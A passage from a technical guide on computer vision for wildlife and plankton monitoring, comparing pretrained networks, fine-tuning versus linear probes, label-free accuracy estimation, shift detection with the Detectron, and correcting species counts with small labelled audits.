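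Standard t-SNE also cannot add a new image to an existing map. The operator has to run it again on the old and new images together, and the clusters may move, so two monthly maps are not comparable. UMAP can add images to an existing map, but it positions them by their nearest reference images, so a batch from a foggy lens can appear inside the old clusters. An operator who sees a suspicious cluster should look at the images in it and measure the distances in the original representation.

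## Choosing the pretrained representation

Few monitoring projects have enough labelled images to train a network from scratch, so most start with a pretrained one. How that network was trained largely determines which changes in the images will alter its features and which details of an animal those features contain.

### What the training rewards

A supervised ImageNet network is trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, or 21,841 if the full collection is used. Its features capture whatever helps to tell those classes apart, including the scenery if a class usually appears in the same kind of place. They are less likely to capture details that aren't needed to distinguish any of the classes, such as the shape of a copepod's antennae.

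Self-supervised networks learn without labels. In momentum contrast (MoCo), a program alters each image in two ways, for example by blurring it or changing the contrast. The network learns to produce similar features for the two versions and different features for other images. In the DINO models, a student network receives one crop of an image and learns to reproduce a teacher network's output for another crop. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. DINOv2 also trains the student to fill in hidden patches, and DINOv3 uses a larger network, more images and an extra loss term that stops the patch features from deteriorating during long training. If the alterations include brightness and colour, the features should change little when the lighting changes. But two crops of the same photograph usually share a background, so the features can still encode it.

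Image–text networks such as CLIP learn to match photographs with their captions. With u for the features of an image and t for those of a caption, the network gives caption j the probability

p(j | image) = exp(u · tⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(u · tₖ / τ)

where the sum runs over a batch of captions and the constant τ controls how far the best match stands out. Training raises the probability of the true caption. Captions on the web often mention the setting but seldom the number of bands on a bee's abdomen, so this training gives little reason to keep fine body detail. Once trained, the network can classify zero-shot, which means without labelled images from the site. The operator writes a caption for each species, and the best match becomes the label.

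In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) replaced the captions with the names of organisms, from kingdom to species. They started from a CLIP network and trained it on 214 million images of 952,257 taxa, mixed with 26 million ordinary captioned pictures to preserve its general knowledge. The largest source supplied 151 million citizen-science photographs and 52 million museum images, but only 0.6 million camera-trap images.

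Google's SpeciesNet, by contrast, was trained on more than 65 million camera-trap images. *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet* (Sharma and Zhao, 2026) explains how it works. Its classifier gives each detected animal one of more than 2,000 labels, which include species, broader groups such as the cat family, and "blank", "human" and "vehicle". If the detector finds nothing, the classifier uses the whole image. A geographical filter then removes species that do not occur in the country, so an Australian project will not get the label "lion". The filter prevents some errors but does not make the features more stable.

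The table shows what one would expect from each kind of training.

| Network | Background | Lighting | Fine body detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ImageNet | A clue wherever it predicts the class | Stable only within the range of the training photographs | Present if the ImageNet classes require it |
| DINO line | Present, because both crops share it | Stable if training altered brightness and colour | Present if it survives cropping and blurring |
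| CLIP line | Present, because captions mention it | Captions seldom mention it | Often missing |
| BioCLIP 2 | A clue wherever habitat predicts the species | Varied, but few camera-trap images | Present, because species names require it |
| SpeciesNet | Weaker, because the classifier sees crops | Varied, because the cameras run day and night | Present for species on its list |

The earlier results on the Waterbirds pictures and on factory inspection with DINOv3 features fit these expectations, but neither isolates the effect of pretraining.

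#### Differences that the labels leave out

Gu and colleagues found that BioCLIP 2 keeps differences within a species, such as those between juveniles and adults, even though it is trained on species names. These differences also become easier to separate as the training set grows. Let μₖ be the features of the name of species k, and δ the difference in features between a juvenile and an adult. Going from adult to juvenile changes the match with species k in proportion to μₖ · δ. If δ is at right angles to the features of every species name, none of the matches change, so removing δ would not help the network match images to species names.

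The researchers measured how close the network comes to this with the ratio

ρ = (squared length of the part of δ that lies in species directions) / (squared length of δ)

If δ has a length of 5 and the part in species directions has a length of 1, ρ is 4%. The ratio fell as the training set grew from 1 million to 214 million images. Badea and colleagues found similar directions in X-ray networks, along which features could change without affecting the outputs. A test on BioCLIP 2's full representation might therefore detect an influx of juveniles that hardly affects the species scores. The BioCLIP 2 researchers studied age and sex this way, but not lighting or background.

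### Comparisons on monitoring images

Gu and colleagues compared several networks on images of animals, plants and fungi. The table shows accuracy with no labelled images and with five per class. The camera-trap figures are averages over five datasets.

| Network | Camera traps, no labels | Camera traps, five per class | Plankton, five per class | Birds, five per class | Insects, five per class |
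|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ImageNet | – | 48.0% | 40.1% | 57.5% | 30.1% |
| DINOv2 | – | 66.8% | 48.7% | 73.7% | 14.7% |
| CLIP | 29.5% | 53.9% | 48.2% | 68.2% | 50.6% |
| BioCLIP 2 | 53.9% | 67.7% | 50.5% | 92.4% | 89.3% |

BioCLIP 2 has a large lead on birds and insects, where fine body detail matters most. On camera traps it leads DINOv2 by only 0.9 points, which is within the margin of error, although DINOv2 learned from general photographs without labels. DINOv3 is newer, so the comparison may understate what self-supervised networks can now do. DINOv2 did very poorly on one insect collection but scored 31.7% on a second, slightly above CLIP, so the first result doesn't show that it is unsuitable for insects in general.

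Training on biological images did not always help. BioTrove-CLIP, trained entirely on iNaturalist images, scored 47.9% on camera traps with five images per class, six points below ordinary CLIP. The original BioCLIP scored 54.3%, about the same as CLIP. Photographs that people take of animals they have noticed may not prepare a model well for camera-trap images, which can show only an animal's hindquarters in infrared light.

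BioCLIP 2's accuracy also varies widely between camera traps. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* reports zero-shot balanced accuracy above 90% at 161 of 546 traps and between 50% and 80% at another 162.

### Accuracy on the line

An operator who has scores only from an in-dataset test needs to know whether the better network will also do better in deployment. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, investigated this with more than 3,000 trained models. For each pair of datasets, they followed three steps:

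1. Train many models on the first dataset, varying the design, the settings and the number of images.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out images from the first dataset and on images from the second.
3. Plot each model as a point, with in-dataset accuracy on the horizontal axis and deployment accuracy on the vertical axis.

Both axes use the probit scale Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, which stretches the ends of the range, where accuracy has little room to rise. On this scale, the points often lie close to a straight line:

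Φ⁻¹(deployment accuracy) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(in-dataset accuracy)

If a is −0.6 and b is 1, a model with 80% in-dataset accuracy should reach 60% in deployment, one with 90% should reach 75%, and one with 95% should reach 85%.

**Effective robustness** is how far a model's deployment accuracy lies above the line for models trained only on the first dataset. A model with 90% in-dataset and 80% deployment accuracy has an effective robustness of about five points. A model with 95% and 85% has none, but it makes fewer errors in deployment. Effective robustness helps researchers tell whether a method does more than raise in-dataset accuracy, but an operator should choose a model by its deployment accuracy.

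#### How well camera traps follow the line

R² is the share of the variation in models' deployment scores that the line explains. It was 0.996 for ImageNet and a newly collected copy of its test set, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. On iWildCam, where the test images come from new camera traps, it was 0.881 for 66 networks pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 for 63 networks trained from scratch. A large lead on the in-dataset test is therefore good evidence for choosing one pretrained network over another, but a small lead isn't. The points also followed the line less closely when Miller and colleagues split the iWildCam data differently.

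The pretrained networks on iWildCam also followed a different line from the others, whereas on satellite images both groups followed the same one. Miller and colleagues conjecture that this is because ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which helps with new camera positions but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above. The strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also affected the relationship on iWildCam.

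In some of the experiments, there was no useful linear relationship between accuracy on the original dataset and accuracy on new data. Among models with 95% in-dataset accuracy on tissue images, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level for two classes, to 95%.

#### Why a line can appear

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model of two classes whose averages are +μ and −μ, with equal scatter in every direction. A shift multiplies the distance between the averages by α and the scatter by γ, and also moves the averages in a random direction. With many features, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one the classifier uses, so this movement has little effect. What remains is

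Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, accuracy falls from 90% to about 82%, and from 95% to about 88%.

The model also suggests when the line should fail. If the pretraining images contain information about the direction of the shift, a pretrained network can lie above the line. The line can also fail if the shift adds scatter in different proportions from the original scatter. Consistent with this, R² on CIFAR-10 was 0.44 when the researchers added equal noise in all directions and 0.93 when the noise varied in the same way as the images.

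In experiments that included satellite images but not camera-trap images, changing the number of training images changed models' accuracy, but the models stayed on the same line relating in-dataset accuracy to deployment accuracy. Adding images from the same sources may therefore raise deployment accuracy only by as much as the gain in in-dataset accuracy predicts.

### Gains on ImageNet and gains in practice

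Miller and colleagues compared accuracy on two sets of images for the same task. Choosing a network by its ImageNet score makes a different assumption, that a network that sorts everyday photographs well will also be better at another task after retraining. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested this in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* with 19 networks whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 57% to 83%. They retrained each on six practical datasets and tuned its settings carefully. The table gives the slope of the fitted line for networks above 70% on ImageNet, with all measures on a scale from 0 to 100.

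| Task | Gain for ten more points on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Proteins in human cells | 2.9 points |
| Animals in camera traps | 1.1 points |
| Melanoma | 0.5 points |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.2 points |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.1 points |
| Land use from satellites | 0.0 points |

The gains are small, and the points are widely scattered around most of the lines. For camera traps, the correlation is only 0.17, and the test images came from the same locations as the training images, so the result is not evidence about new sites.

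A flat line could mean that a task has little room for improvement. To check this, Fang and colleagues took four of the datasets from public competitions, where the best entries show what is possible. For diabetic eye disease, the winning entry scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with the clinicians' grades, while the researchers' best networks reached 0.896. There was therefore room to improve, but newer network designs did not raise the score. Stronger alterations of colour and geometry in training added 0.03, or three points on the table's scale. The satellite dataset has no such competition, so its flat line could mean that the task is easy.

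Earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues had found consistent gains on 12 other datasets, but all of those, like ImageNet, consisted of pictures from the web. The ImageNet ranking also did not carry over in the diatom study described earlier. Operators who rely on a leaderboard should therefore look for one based on monitoring images similar to their own.

### How fine-tuning can distort good features

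There are two common ways to adapt a pretrained network. A linear probe leaves the network unchanged and trains only a new final layer, also called the head. Fine-tuning trains the network and the head together. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, show that fine-tuning can damage features that were already good. (The lead author is not the Kumar of the study on discriminant analysis in the previous section.)

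Suppose, for example, that the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the pretrained network supplies one feature, x₁ + x₂. A head that multiplies this feature by 2 is correct for every image. But x₂ is zero in all the training images, perhaps because it describes something that the camera records only at night.

A linear probe sets the head to 2, and so gets the night images right too. Fine-tuning usually starts with a random head or one set to zero. If the head starts at zero, training raises both the head v and the weight b that the feature gives to x₁. The weight of x₂ stays at 1 because no training image changes it. With small steps, b² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, and training stops when v × b = 2, which gives v ≈ 1.25 and b ≈ 1.60.

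| Method | Head | Feature | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 2 | x₁ + x₂ | 2x₁ + 2x₂ |
| Fine-tuning | 1.25 | 1.60x₁ + x₂ | 2x₁ + 1.25x₂ |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 2 | x₁ + x₂ | 2x₁ + 2x₂ |

All three methods fit the training images perfectly, but fine-tuning gives x₂ too little weight. Starting fine-tuning from the probe's head avoids this because the training error is already zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing.

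The linear probe's advantage over fine-tuning depends on good pretrained features. If the correct output were 2x₁ + x₂, the probe would still give 2x₁ + 2x₂ and be wrong by 1 for each unit of x₂, while fine-tuning would be wrong by only 0.25. When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning also usually fits the training data better because, unlike the probe, it can correct them.

Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on ten shifts between image collections. In one, networks were trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. Another used CIFAR-10.1, a close copy of the CIFAR-10 test set.

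| Test | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Linear probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-dataset, average | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Shifted, average of ten | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Satellite images, in-dataset | 56.5% | 49.1% | 51.8% |
| Satellite images, shifted | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10.1, shifted | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

The linear probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and a recreated ImageNet test set, where the new images closely resemble the old ones. Combining the two methods gave the best average accuracy on both in-dataset and shifted data. On the satellite images, however, the combination was barely more accurate than the linear probe alone after the shift. An operator choosing by in-dataset accuracy would have picked fine-tuning alone for these images, although it was the least accurate of the three methods on other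 continents.

Stopping training earlier did not solve the problem. Even when the researchers used labels from the shifted images to choose when to stop, fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for the probe. Direct evidence for the distortion is weaker. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of in-dataset images further than those of shifted images, as the theory predicts, but only by about 13%.

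### General and in-field pretraining for plankton

Plankton images look very different from the photographs in ImageNet, which is a reason to pretrain on plankton instead. In *In-domain versus out-of-domain transfer learning in plankton image classification*, Maracani, Pastore and colleagues (2023) pretrained a ResNet50 on either plankton images or ImageNet, then fine-tuned it on three smaller plankton collections from different instruments. The table gives the accuracy on test images from those collections.

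| Pretraining | Flow cytometer | Underwater camera | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 plankton images, 83 classes | 86.2% | 87.8% | 84.7% |
| 254,000 plankton images, 80 classes | 87.8% | 87.6% | 82.6% |
| 1.4 million plankton images, 98 classes | 91.2% | 91.4% | – |
| ImageNet, 1.3 million images, 1,000 classes | 93.9% | 92.1% | 85.1% |
| Full ImageNet, 14 million images, 21,841 classes | 94.6% | 93.0% | 88.7% |
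| Full ImageNet, then 254,000 plankton images | 94.6% | 92.4% | 89.1% |

The most informative comparison is between the largest plankton collection and the smaller version of ImageNet, because they are about the same size. Pretraining on ImageNet was better by 2.7 and 0.7 points. Maracani and colleagues conclude that the numbers of images and classes matter more than whether the images show plankton. Adding a round of plankton training after ImageNet made little difference.

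The study has two limits. To keep the comparison clean, the researchers removed the target classes from the two smaller plankton collections, but a real project would keep any images it had of its own species. They also tested only on images from the same collections used for fine-tuning, so the results don't show which pretraining would keep the classifier accurate if the lake changed.

#### The MorphoCluster comparison

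MorphoCluster is a program for labelling plankton images. It groups images with similar features so that an expert can confirm a whole group at once. In *Assessing Representation Learning and Clustering Algorithms for Computer-Assisted Image Annotation*, Schröder and Kiko (2022) tested which features work best for this. They assigned each image to the class with the nearest average features and calculated the F1 score, which is high if each class forms one compact group. The table's columns show which instrument took the test images. UVP5 is an underwater camera.

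| Training of the features | UVP5 | Scanner | Flow cytometer | Towed camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 13.4% | 21.4% | 34.7% | 39.0% |
| UVP5 images, with labels | 38.0% | 18.2% | 15.5% | 30.5% |
| Scanner images, with labels | 11.5% | 62.5% | 17.0% | 25.2% |
| Images from the test instrument, without labels (MoCo) | 13.9% | 21.6% | – | – |

Training on labels from the same instrument as the evaluated images roughly tripled the score compared with ImageNet weights alone. Training on labels from a different plankton instrument lowered the score in every case, by half or more on the flow cytometer images. Since all these networks started from ImageNet weights, training on one instrument made their features worse for the others. Feature distortion would explain this, although Schröder and Kiko did not test for it.

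Self-supervised training scored barely better than ImageNet training but was more useful for labelling. In a simulation with scanner images, the program could sort 57% of the images with self-supervised features and 39% with ImageNet features. The self-supervised features also produced about twice as many groups for the expert to name. With features trained on the labels of the same images, the program sorted 84%, which is an upper limit because a real project would not have those labels yet.

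### Whether to train a model for one field

The best argument for field-specific training is that it helps distinguish species by fine body detail. With five labelled images per class, BioCLIP 2 scored 19 points higher than DINOv2 on birds and 75 points higher on one of the insect collections. BioCLIP 2 can also name species for which a project has no labelled images. The MorphoCluster results show how much labels from the right instrument can help.

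However, training BioCLIP 2 took ten days on 32 H100 graphics processors, or 7,680 processor hours, in addition to the work of collecting and cleaning 214 million images. With less data, the benefit is uncertain. When Gu and colleagues trained the network on only one million images, it did worse than the original CLIP at recognising the traits of animals. BioCLIP 2 led DINOv2 by an average of 10.2 points across five tasks other than naming known species, but about four-fifths of this lead came from two tasks, recognising traits and identifying new plant species. *WildIng* (2026) reports that models adapted to camera traps still perform poorly in other regions and on species that were not in their training data.

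The plankton studies and BioCLIP 2 tested very different kinds of field-specific training, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. The plankton networks were trained on at most 98 classes, usually from one instrument, while BioCLIP 2 started from a general network and was trained on hundreds of thousands of taxa from many sources. A network trained on a narrow collection seems to learn features particular to one instrument's pictures, whereas a broad collection can teach it the differences between species. No study has varied breadth alone, so this explanation remains unproven.

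A single monitoring project therefore seldom has good reason to pretrain its own network. Its labelled images are more useful for training a head on existing features and for finding which features suit the site. Comparing candidate networks takes little compute, because each has to process the images only once. The project should train a linear probe on each network's features using images from some cameras and test it on images from others, since the networks may rank differently at new sites.

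Frames from one camera resemble one another, so ordinary margins of error would make small differences between models look more certain than they are. To account for this, Fergus compares DeepFaune-SSA with SpeciesNet and other models using 1,000 random resamples of whole camera sites, or of image sequences where the site is unknown, with the same resamples for every model. He scores the labels by genus as well as by species. The test images should be new to every candidate, which is hard to guarantee for a network trained on tens of millions of pictures, so a project's own recent, unpublished images are the safest choice.

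## Estimating accuracy and correcting counts without labelling everything

An operator who knows that the images have changed still has to find out how many of the classifier's labels are wrong and how far off the counts are. Experts can label only a small share of the images, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from unlabelled images, either alone or combined with a few labelled ones.

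### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Suppose that a camera records only two kinds of image, plain and spotted, and that the classifier labels every plain image A and every spotted image B. The test set matches the first section's worked example. Of 900 images of class A, 855 are plain and 45 spotted. Of 100 images of class B, 70 are spotted and 30 plain. The classifier is right on 92.5% of them. In deployment, 375 of 1,000 images are spotted, compared with 115 in the test set. Several different changes could have produced this batch:

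| What changed | Images that really show B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the class frequencies | 500 | 82.5% |
| Only the mix of plain and spotted images | 250 | 83.2% |
| Only the appearance of class A | 100 | 66.5% |

In the first row, each class looks the same as before, but B has become more common. In the second, a spotted image still has a 61% chance of showing B and a plain one a 3% chance, as in the test set. In the third, the class mix is still 90:10, but a third of the A images now have spots, perhaps because of droplets on the lens. The operator sees the same 1,000 images in all three cases, so no calculation on the images can show which case applies. Accuracy could also be zero, if every spotted image now showed A and every plain one showed B.

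Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this. Even someone who knows the training distribution and the deployment images perfectly can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only by assuming enough about the shift to leave one possible P(y|x), the probability of each class given the image. Anyone who knew P(y|x) could also build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier. No single method can therefore work for every kind of shift. Whichever shift has really occurred, a method that assumes class-frequency shift will give the answer in the table's first row, and a method that assumes covariate shift will give the answer in the second.

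*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that performance estimators commonly assume that only the mix of images changes, while P(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. This assumption is often doubtful in monitoring, because a dirty lens or a new mix of species can change P(y|x) for any image that is hard to identify.

### Estimates from confidence and agreement

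The simplest estimate of accuracy is **average confidence**, the mean of each incoming image's highest class probability. It is correct if the network is calibrated in deployment, meaning that it is right on 80% of the images it classifies with 80% confidence, and likewise at other levels. Networks are often too confident, even on images like those in their training data. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing all the class scores by a constant before the softmax. The constant is chosen using labelled validation images, so the calibration may not hold at a new site.

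The **difference of confidences** method estimates accuracy in deployment by taking the accuracy on validation images and subtracting the drop in average confidence between validation and deployment. It assumes that accuracy falls by as many percentage points as confidence does, so it allows for a constant error in calibration.

**Average thresholded confidence** (ATC), the method that Garg and colleagues propose, counts images instead of averaging their confidence:

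1. Classify the labelled validation images and record the confidence of each.
2. Find the threshold below which the share of validation images equals the error rate on them.
3. Classify the unlabelled incoming images. The share above the threshold is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose that a classifier is right on eight of ten validation images, and that its confidences are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.45. A threshold of 0.65 leaves two images below it, which matches the number of errors, though the two images need not be the ones the classifier got wrong. If ten incoming images have confidences of 0.98, 0.93, 0.88, 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.66, 0.61, 0.52 and 0.40, seven lie above the threshold, so the estimated accuracy is 70%. For the same images, average confidence would give 73% and the difference of confidences 72%. The method assumes that the number of images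 below the same threshold still matches the number of errors in deployment.

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC estimates accuracy correctly in a simple model with one reliable feature and one misleading feature, such as the scenery, if the only thing that changes is how often the misleading feature agrees with the class. If the reliable feature also changes, so that its values extend less far from the boundary between the classes, ATC overestimates accuracy.

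**Agreement between models** requires a second network, trained on the same images from a different random start. The estimated accuracy is the share of incoming images on which the two networks agree. If there are two classes and each network is wrong on 20% of the images, the estimate is correct only if the second network also misclassifies exactly half of the images that the first gets wrong. If both networks learned to rely on the same scenery, they may make exactly the same errors at a new site. They would then agree on every image, and the estimated accuracy would be 100%.

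**Importance weighting** reuses the labelled images but gives more weight to those that resemble the incoming ones. In the example with plain and spotted images, each spotted test image would count 375/115 = 3.3 times and each plain one 0.7 times, which gives an estimate of 83.2%. This estimate is correct only in the second row of the table.

#### How large the errors are

The newest comparison is by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*. They also propose a new method, FRAP, which asks for a second opinion from an image–text network such as CLIP:

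1. Calculate the class probabilities of the monitored classifier and of CLIP for every incoming image.
2. Rescale CLIP's scores with a single temperature, chosen to bring its probabilities as close as possible to the classifier's over the whole batch. Without this step, CLIP's probabilities are nearly equal for all classes.
3. For each image, average the two sets of probabilities, weighting each network by its confidence.
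4. Multiply the classifier's probability for each class by the averaged one, and add up the products to get a score.
5. Set a threshold on labelled validation images as in ATC. The share of incoming images below it is the estimated error.

For example, if the classifier gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and CLIP gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 0.75. If CLIP instead gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the score drops to 0.61. A confident classifier can therefore get a low score when CLIP disagrees with it.

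The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The satellite images come from the FMoW land-use task. The ATC results are for the version that uses entropy instead of the highest probability.

| Method | Satellite images, Garg and colleagues | Satellite images, Li and colleagues | All 18 tests, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.8 | 4.0 | 12.3 |
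| Difference of confidences | 4.5 | 3.6 | 12.7 |
| Importance weighting | 4.3 | 3.7 | 13.8 |
| Agreement between models | 5.7 | 6.0 | 14.9 |
| ATC | 2.7 | 2.3 | 8.5 |
| COTT | – | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| FRAP with CLIP | – | 3.4 | 6.5 |

COTT measures how far the predicted probabilities would have to move to match the class frequencies of the training set. It was the best of the older methods on average but one of the worst on satellite images. FRAP beat COTT by only 0.2 points on average, and it did worse than ATC on satellite images. Li and colleagues acknowledge that FRAP's success depends on how well the image–text network performs on the images being classified.

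CLIP's predictions also seem to contribute less than one might expect. When Li and colleagues replaced them with random probabilities, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's.

On CIFAR-10, ATC's average error was 3 to 4 points in the tests by Garg and colleagues but 13 to 14 points in those by Li and colleagues. The tests by Li and colleagues included networks from different stages of training, which may explain the difference. An operator can't assume that the error published for one network will hold for another.

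All the methods did badly when a class contained kinds of object missing from its training images. Garg and colleagues tested this with broad classes made by merging ImageNet categories. Even after temperature scaling, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by 7 to 18 points on average, depending on the collection, and estimates based on agreement between models were off by 21 to 30. Plankton projects have many such broad classes, and a new species of rotifer would create this situation.

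Neither paper tested images from camera traps, so the satellite figures are the only ones here from a monitoring task. A project with labelled images from earlier seasons can test the method itself by estimating each season's accuracy without the labels, then comparing the estimate with the accuracy measured using them. This shows how well the method worked on past shifts, though the next one may be of a different kind.

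### Testing whether a shift is harmful

Two-sample tests raise alarms for shifts that don't affect accuracy. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces the Detectron, a test designed to detect only shifts that might make the classifier less accurate. It checks whether the training images still determine how the incoming images should be labelled. The operator trains copies of the classifier to label the training images correctly but contradict the original classifier on the incoming images. A copy can do this easily if the incoming images are unfamiliar, but if they resemble the training images, it can hardly contradict the original without also making errors on the training images.

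The procedure for m incoming images is as follows:

1. Start from the deployed classifier f and continue training a copy g. On training images, g has to give the correct label. On incoming images, it has to give any label except f's.
2. Give each incoming image a weight of 1/(m + 1). Contradicting f on all m images then counts for less than a single training image, so g learns to disagree only where this costs it nothing.
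3. Remove the images on which g contradicts f, and train another copy on the rest. Stop after five copies.
4. Calculate the share of incoming images on which any copy contradicted f.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with 100 random sets of m reference images that f has not seen in training. Raise the alarm if the share in step 4 is higher than in 95 of the 100 sets.

For the incoming images, training minimises the disagreement loss

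loss(x) = −(1/(N − 1)) × Σ log g_c(x), summed over all classes c except f's label

where N is the number of classes and g_c(x) is the probability that g gives to class c. The loss is smallest when g gives no probability to f's label and spreads it evenly over the other classes.

In a second version of the test, the operator averages the probabilities from f and all the copies for each image and calculates the entropy of the average. The operator then compares the entropies of the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The table shows how often this version and three other tests detected a shift at the 5% level. The tissue images come from different hospitals, and CIFAR-10.1 is the recreated CIFAR-10 test set.

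| Test | Tissue, 10 images | Tissue, 50 images | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron (entropy) | 97% | 100% | 35% | 92% |
| Kernel test with a trained kernel | 42% | 69% | 24% | 5% |
| Tests on the classifier's outputs | 16% | 87% | 7% | 12% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 11% | 59% | 3% | 4% |

The Detectron needs fewer images than the other tests. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) chose it for this reason, describing it as the best performer with fewer than 100 images. On CIFAR-10, the images on which the early copies disagreed with the original classifier tended to be ones it had misclassified, so they are worth having an expert check.

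The results are weaker evidence that the Detectron raises no alarm during harmless shifts, because all the shifts in this comparison lowered accuracy. The detection rates therefore don't measure how often a harmless shift would trigger an alarm. Ginsberg and colleagues describe the test as highly sensitive to distinguishing features of the images. It also assumes that P(y|x) stays the same, and an alarm doesn't show how much accuracy the classifier has lost. The 100 reference sets require training up to 500 copies, although each needs only a few rounds and the operator can do this before deployment. Like the other tests, the Detectron needs images from separate events.

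### Correcting the counts

Projects that estimate abundance are often more interested in how common a species is than in the accuracy of single labels. If the classifier's error rates are known, simple algebra can correct the count. Let p be the true share of images that show the species. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of these images that the classifier labels correctly, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all other images to which it wrongly gives the same label. The share of images with the label is then

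observed = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives the adjusted count:

p = (observed − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, an observed share of 13.5% means that the true share is 0.085/0.85 = 10%. The correction works however much the true share changes, as long as both rates stay the same. If 30% of the images showed the species, the classifier would label 30.5% of them as showing it, and the formula would return 30%.

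An appearance shift changes the rates. Suppose cloudy water lowers the TPR to 0.60 while the true share stays at 10%. The observed share is then 0.06 + 0.045 = 10.5%, which is nearly right by chance. But an operator who still uses the old TPR calculates (0.105 − 0.05)/0.85 = 6.5%. The correction increases the error from half a percentage point to three and a half, and the species seems to have declined by a third. Such corrections failed on the lake plankton, which fits this pattern.

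For rare species, the false positive rate matters most. If a species appears in 1% of images and the false positive rate rises from 5% to 6%, the adjusted count more than doubles, to 2.2% of images. If the rate falls, the adjusted count can be negative.

#### Many classes

With more than two classes, the operator needs the whole confusion matrix C. The following matrix is an example for three classes:

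| Label given | True deer | True boar | True hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 90% | 10% | 5% |
| Boar | 8% | 85% | 5% |
| Hare | 2% | 5% | 90% |

If π is the list of true class frequencies and q the list of label frequencies, then q = Cπ. Inverting the matrix gives the true frequencies:

π = C⁻¹ q

If 57.5% of the labels are "deer", 30.8% "boar" and 11.7% "hare", the estimated true mix is 60%, 30% and 10%. Weighting the per-class rates by this mix, as in the first section, gives an estimated accuracy of 0.54 + 0.255 + 0.09 = 88.5%. Both this estimate and the corrected counts are valid only if each class looks the same as before.

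The correction also magnifies chance errors when the classifier confuses two species. Suppose it labels 60% of Grant's gazelles and 40% of Thomson's gazelles as "Grant's gazelle". The two rates differ by only 0.2, so a chance error of two percentage points in the observed share becomes ten points in the adjusted share. Merging such classes or labelling some images by hand gives a more useful result.

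### What a small labelled audit buys

An audit is a random sample of images from deployment that an expert labels. If n images are independent and the classifier is right on a share a of them, the 95% margin of error for its accuracy is approximately

±1.96 × √( a(1 − a) / n )

For 200 images and an accuracy of 80%, this is ±5.5 points. Other sample sizes give the following margins at the same accuracy:

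| Labelled images | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±11.1 points |
| 100 | ±7.8 points |
| 200 | ±5.5 points |
| 400 | ±3.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points |

The audit's margin of ±5.5 points covers 95% of cases, whereas ATC's error of 2.3 points on satellite images is an average. The average error of an audit of 200 images is also about 2.3 points. FRAP's average error over all 18 tests was 6.5 points, which an audit of 24 random images would match at an accuracy of 80%. The audit also works for every kind of shift, including a change in what the labels mean. Label-free estimates are therefore most useful for deciding which of many cameras to audit first, or for following accuracy between audits.

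The labelled images have to be a random sample. Accuracy will look too low if experts label only the images the classifier is unsure about, and too high if they skip the ones they cannot identify. The margin of error also assumes independent images, so an operator should draw events at random and take one frame from each.

A random audit gives little information about rare species. If a lynx appears in 2% of the images, a sample of 200 contains about four of them. To find out how many "lynx" labels are correct, the operator can draw a separate sample from the images with that label. Estimating how many lynxes the classifier misses is much harder. If an expert checks 200 images that the classifier labelled "empty" and finds no lynx, up to 1.5% of the "empty" images could still contain one. For 100,000 such images, that would be up to 1,500 missed images.

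### Prediction-powered inference

An audit of 200 images out of 10,000 makes no use of the other 9,800. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the classifier's labels for all the images and the audit to correct them. To estimate the share of images that show class B, an operator takes these steps:

1. Run the classifier on all N images and calculate the share that it labels B.
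2. Draw n of the images at random and have an expert label them.
3. For each audited image, calculate the error of the label: +1 if the classifier missed a B, −1 if it wrongly reported one, and 0 otherwise.
4. Average these errors over the n audited images.
5. Add this average to the share from step 1.
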